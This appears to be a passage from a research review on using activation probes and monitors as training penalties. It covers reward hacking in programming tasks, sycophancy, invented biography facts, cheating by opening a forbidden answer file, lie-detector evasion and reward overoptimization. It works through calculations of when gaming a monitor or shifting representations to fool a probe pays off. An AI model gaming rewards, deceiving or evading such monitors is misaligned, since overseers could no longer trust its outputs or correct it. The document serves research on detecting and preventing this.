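The two-number example shows how a model can learn honesty where it is able to and still end up gaming the probe. Honest text scores 2 and false text −1, and when gradients flow through the probe, the pressure to shift the activation of false text is proportional to the share of false text. Suppose the model learns to write honest text on 80% of prompts but can't on the rest. The pressure then stays at 0.2 as training continues. If each step moves the activation by 0.01 times the pressure, false text will score as well as honest text after 1,500 steps. After 400 steps it still scores only −0.2, so a developer who stopped there would report that the probe had not been gamed. If the model could be honest on 99% of prompts, the same shift would take 30,000 steps.

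### How task difficulty changes the comparison

In the programming experiments with Qwen3-4B described earlier, a correct solution earned 3.5 points in total and most failed attempts earned 0.5. Overwriting the function that tested the code also earned 3.5, and the penalty for a flagged answer was 3 points.

Suppose the model solves a share s of the problems it honestly attempts. The monitor catches a share r of the hacks and wrongly flags a share f of the honest attempts. The average rewards are then

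honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f

hack: 3.5 − 3r.

Honest work earns more reward than gaming only if s, the share of problems the model solves, is greater than 1 − r + f. With r at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the model has to solve more than 20% of the problems.

| Share of problems solved | Honest attempt | Hack caught 90% of the time | Hack the monitor always misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.67 | 0.80 | 3.50 |
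| 35% | 1.25 | 0.80 | 3.50 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.50 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 3.50 |

One failed run in *Steering RL Training* used a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, and hacks came to earn about 0.8 points on average. Most honest attempts failed and earned 0.5, so training made hacking more common even though the monitor was still accurate. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1.

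Wong and colleagues tested the effect of problem difficulty directly with three training sets of equal size. The model initially solved 20% of the problems in the hardest set and 49% in the easiest. Without any monitor, it learned to hack in all runs on the hardest set but in only 60% of runs on the easiest, where hacking also appeared about 70 steps later. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed hacking on test problems only slightly. This is some of the best evidence that models take the easiest route to reward, because some kept solving problems honestly even though hacking would have earned more reward.

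But developers can't usually keep the problems easy. A problem that a model always solves teaches it nothing, because every attempt gets the same reward, so developers remove such problems and add harder ones. *Steering RL Training* dropped every problem that Qwen had solved in all 16 attempts. This practice keeps the success rate of honest work down throughout training.

In a second task, Wong and colleagues found that a model can learn to game the reward even when the right answer earns more. Patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. A model that always agreed with the patient would therefore average 0.75, and one that ignored the suggestion would have to diagnose correctly about three-quarters of the time to beat that. The model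 became more sycophantic during training, and a simple probe penalty did not reduce this. Sycophancy returned to the level of a model trained without the loophole only after Wong and colleagues used easier questions, lowered the probe's threshold and discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them.

On a third task, writing biographies, invented facts raised the reward. The probe had caught 68% of such cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The same three changes reduced the problem by just 9 percentage points.

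A larger penalty discourages hacking but also increases the reward for fooling the probe. In the programming task, Wong and colleagues found that when the penalty made up more of the reward, models hacked less but their representations shifted more. When they made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubled its weight, the models in 40% of the runs degenerated and stopped giving correct answers. Discarding flagged answers prevented representation shift in the probe runs, but some models still learned to hack through text-level gaming.

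These were small models on tasks with one known loophole. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models hacked in 50% to 96% of attempts on three benchmarks of longer, multi-step tasks. It counts hacking broadly, including recalling a solution from memory when told to work it out. Even so, a developer training such a model on such tasks would start with far more cheating to suppress than the 0.09% in Qwen3-4B's programming answers.

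### Lie detectors that produce honesty or evasion

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave found both outcomes on a single task. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and used a lie detector to help label which answer in each pair was better. They then trained models on those preferences and measured how often the models still deceived.

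Whether models became honest or learned to evade the detector depended on how much the training method explored, how many lies the detector caught and how strong the KL penalty was. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model keeps writing new answers, some models evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

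This supports a conditional form of the easiest-route argument. A better detector makes evasive lies rarer, and a stronger KL penalty makes it harder for the model to move toward them. DPO trains on existing answers, so the model has fewer chances to find a new kind of lie and be rewarded for it. All three measures make evasion harder without making honesty easier to learn. If a developer applies them too weakly, the model can end up lying more often and still passing the detector.

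### A forbidden answer file

In November 2026, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire published a test in which cheating was easy and very common. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown number puzzles like those of Yeung and Ramaswamy, but the prompt gave only a range containing the target. They put the target in a separate file and instructed the model not to open it. A solution on the nth attempt earned 0.8 + 0.2/n points, which is 1 for the first attempt and 0.9 for the second, and failure earned nothing.

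The penalty was based on a direction in the activations at layer 19. In one version, the direction came from a probe trained on the model's own permitted and forbidden file requests. In another, it was the difference between average activations on honest and cheating solutions to unrelated programming tasks. Each text's score was the highest score of any of its tokens, and it was compared with the scores of 31 other attempts at the same puzzle.

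Fel and colleagues used both live and frozen readings:

- live activations of the model in training, with no gradient through the score
- live activations, with gradients through the score
- activations of a frozen reference model reading the same texts

In its setup description, the paper identifies the frozen reader as Qwen3.6-35B, which is larger than the model being trained, but it later calls the reader the frozen base. If the reader was the larger model, its score was an ordinary reward-model score rather than a self-read reward.

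The model initially opened the forbidden file in about 15% of attempts. Under the ordinary reward, the rate rose to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. All three kinds of probe penalty nearly eliminated the cheating within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98% by the end of the 150 updates. These are averages over three seeds. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three seeds.

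The habit carried over to chess puzzles that came with a forbidden file containing the best move. The starting model opened this file in 30% of games, models trained on the ordinary reward in 99%, and models trained with a probe penalty in at most 0.4%.

However, the puzzles gave the model an unusually easy alternative to cheating. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that noticed this could earn full reward without opening the file. The paper counts such solutions as honest, although they exploit another flaw in the puzzles. Fel and colleagues also scaled the penalty down when the rewards for a puzzle varied little, and to zero when all 32 attempts earned the same. Much of the pressure on the probe would therefore have disappeared as the model mastered the puzzles. The chess results don't test harder tasks under that pressure either, because the models never trained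 on chess.

The experiment also shows that a model can take both routes at once. When gradients flowed through the score, the model stopped cheating, but the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing. Without those gradients, the original probe's accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. A newly fitted probe reached 97% to 98% in every case. The wanted behavior was clearly easy to learn, but the representation still shifted. The easiest-route argument can therefore be right about behavior even when a developer loses the old probe as a monitor.

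### A fast route and a slow one

Fel and colleagues also give a simple case where which of the two routes is easier depends on how long training lasts. They train a two-layer linear network that uses wanted features and one unwanted feature, then delete the unwanted feature from its activations and continue training. The network can recover its accuracy by relying more on wanted features that correlate with the deleted one, or by encoding the deleted feature again.

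Let ρ be the correlation between the unwanted feature and the best combination of wanted ones, and let μ set the learning speed. In a simplified version of the model, the network's reliance on the unwanted feature after time t, as a share of the original reliance, is

1 − ½(e^(−μ(1+ρ)t) + e^(−μ(1−ρ)t)).

When ρ is 0.95, the first exponential fades 39 times as fast as the second. At the best stopping point, the network has removed about 98% of the extra error caused by the deletion, but relies on the unwanted feature about half as much as before. If training continues, the remaining error drives that reliance back to its original level. When the correlation is weak, the two phases overlap and stopping early gains almost nothing.

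This is a simple version of the critics' argument. Most of the early improvement comes from the wanted features, and the rest can come only from the unwanted one. A language model trained with a probe reward is much more complicated, and it can remove the remaining pressure to game the reward if it learns to do the whole task honestly.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard description of how gaming grows with optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. A language model then trained against one of the smaller models. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, true reward in reinforcement learning approximately followed

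R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are positive constants fitted to the runs and log is the natural logarithm. The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly gaming erodes it.

To find the peak, set the slope a − b log d − b to zero. This gives

d = e^(a/b − 1),

where the true reward is b times d. It returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b), which is e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

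For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20.

| KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 60 | 1.40 |
| 148 | about 0 |
| 300 | −2.4 |

Halving b to 0.2 moves the peak in true reward from a KL divergence of 20 to almost 3,000. At a divergence of 2, though, the true reward is 1.22 with the higher b and 1.32 with the lower one, so it would be hard to tell from a short run that one reward could be optimized much further than the other before quality began to fall.

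The curve uses the KL divergence of a whole text, but Prasad and colleagues reported it per token. Their figure of less than 0.02 adds up to less than 2 for a text of 100 tokens and less than 20 for a text of 1,000. Nobody knows a and b for their reward, so we can't tell from these figures how close Gemma was to a peak.

There seems to be no published fit of this curve to a probe reward. A fit would make most sense for a frozen reader, which gives each text a fixed score, as Gao's reward models did. With a live reader, a model can raise its score by shifting its activations with almost no increase in KL divergence, so d alone can't predict how much gaming has occurred. A useful fit would also need a measure of the activation shift.

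Later experiments do show the rise and fall. Fel and colleagues extended the 50-update harmfulness runs with a frozen reader to 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01, and the original probe still had an AUC of about 0.85. But the answers had turned into long moral lectures or strings of refusal phrases. The models also answered only 40% and 58% of harmless questions that sounded alarming, down from 80% and 86% at the best checkpoints of the shorter runs. Fel and colleagues conclude that training still needs a KL or length constraint to limit the pressure on the text. This training already included a KL penalty on ordinary requests, which did not prevent the decline.

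A late decline can also occur without a probe. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that gave points for correct answers and extra points for desirable features of an answer. At step 1,302, the reward was still rising but accuracy was falling, and the fall was visible only on held-out problems. Reward-model ensembles can delay such a decline, but they don't remove errors that all the models share.

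### How long the published runs are

Most tests of probe rewards would have ended well before step 1,302. *hacktrace* (2026), which used a probe to penalize reward hacking in programming, ran up to 16 seeds per condition but reports only 120 steps. By comparison, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, according to its 2025 *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

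| Training | Updates | Texts per update | Total texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed harmfulness probes | up to 50 | not compared | not compared |
| *hacktrace* | 120 | not compared | not compared |
| Fel and colleagues, forbidden file | 150 | 512 | 76,800 |
| *Steering RL Training* | 200 | 256 | 51,200 |
| Prasad and colleagues | 360 | not compared | not compared |
| Wong and colleagues, standard runs | 400 | 256 | 102,400 |
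| Wong and colleagues, easiest problems | 800 | 256 | 204,800 |
| Fel and colleagues, longest frozen-reader run | 1,000 | at least 32 | at least 32,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, no probe | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million |

R1-Zero trained for 26 times as many updates, and on 52 times as many texts, as the standard runs of Wong and colleagues. Update counts are only roughly comparable, because learning rates and text lengths differ. The longest frozen-reader run may have used fewer texts than the 150-update puzzle run, but it still ended in useless answers.

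The argument that hidden forms of gaming are too rare to be rewarded depends on how many texts the model writes during training. Suppose the starting model would write a certain undetectable lie once in a million texts. If that rate stayed constant, a run of 102,400 texts would have about a 10% chance of producing the lie even once, so training would usually have no chance to reinforce it. A run of 5.3 million texts would produce it about five times.

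The outcome depends on more than the number of training steps. Results on the easiest programming problems changed little between steps 400 and 800. Honest solutions to those problems earned full reward, and the model could often find them. But the model that Yeung and Ramaswamy trained only on a probe's score collapsed within 100 steps. Stock phrases raised that score more easily than better arithmetic did.

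Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire has tested its method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel, a co-author of the Goodfire paper, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more accurate. Larger models may also find more ways to game a probe. Fel and colleagues leave frontier-scale models and the effect of training duration to future work.
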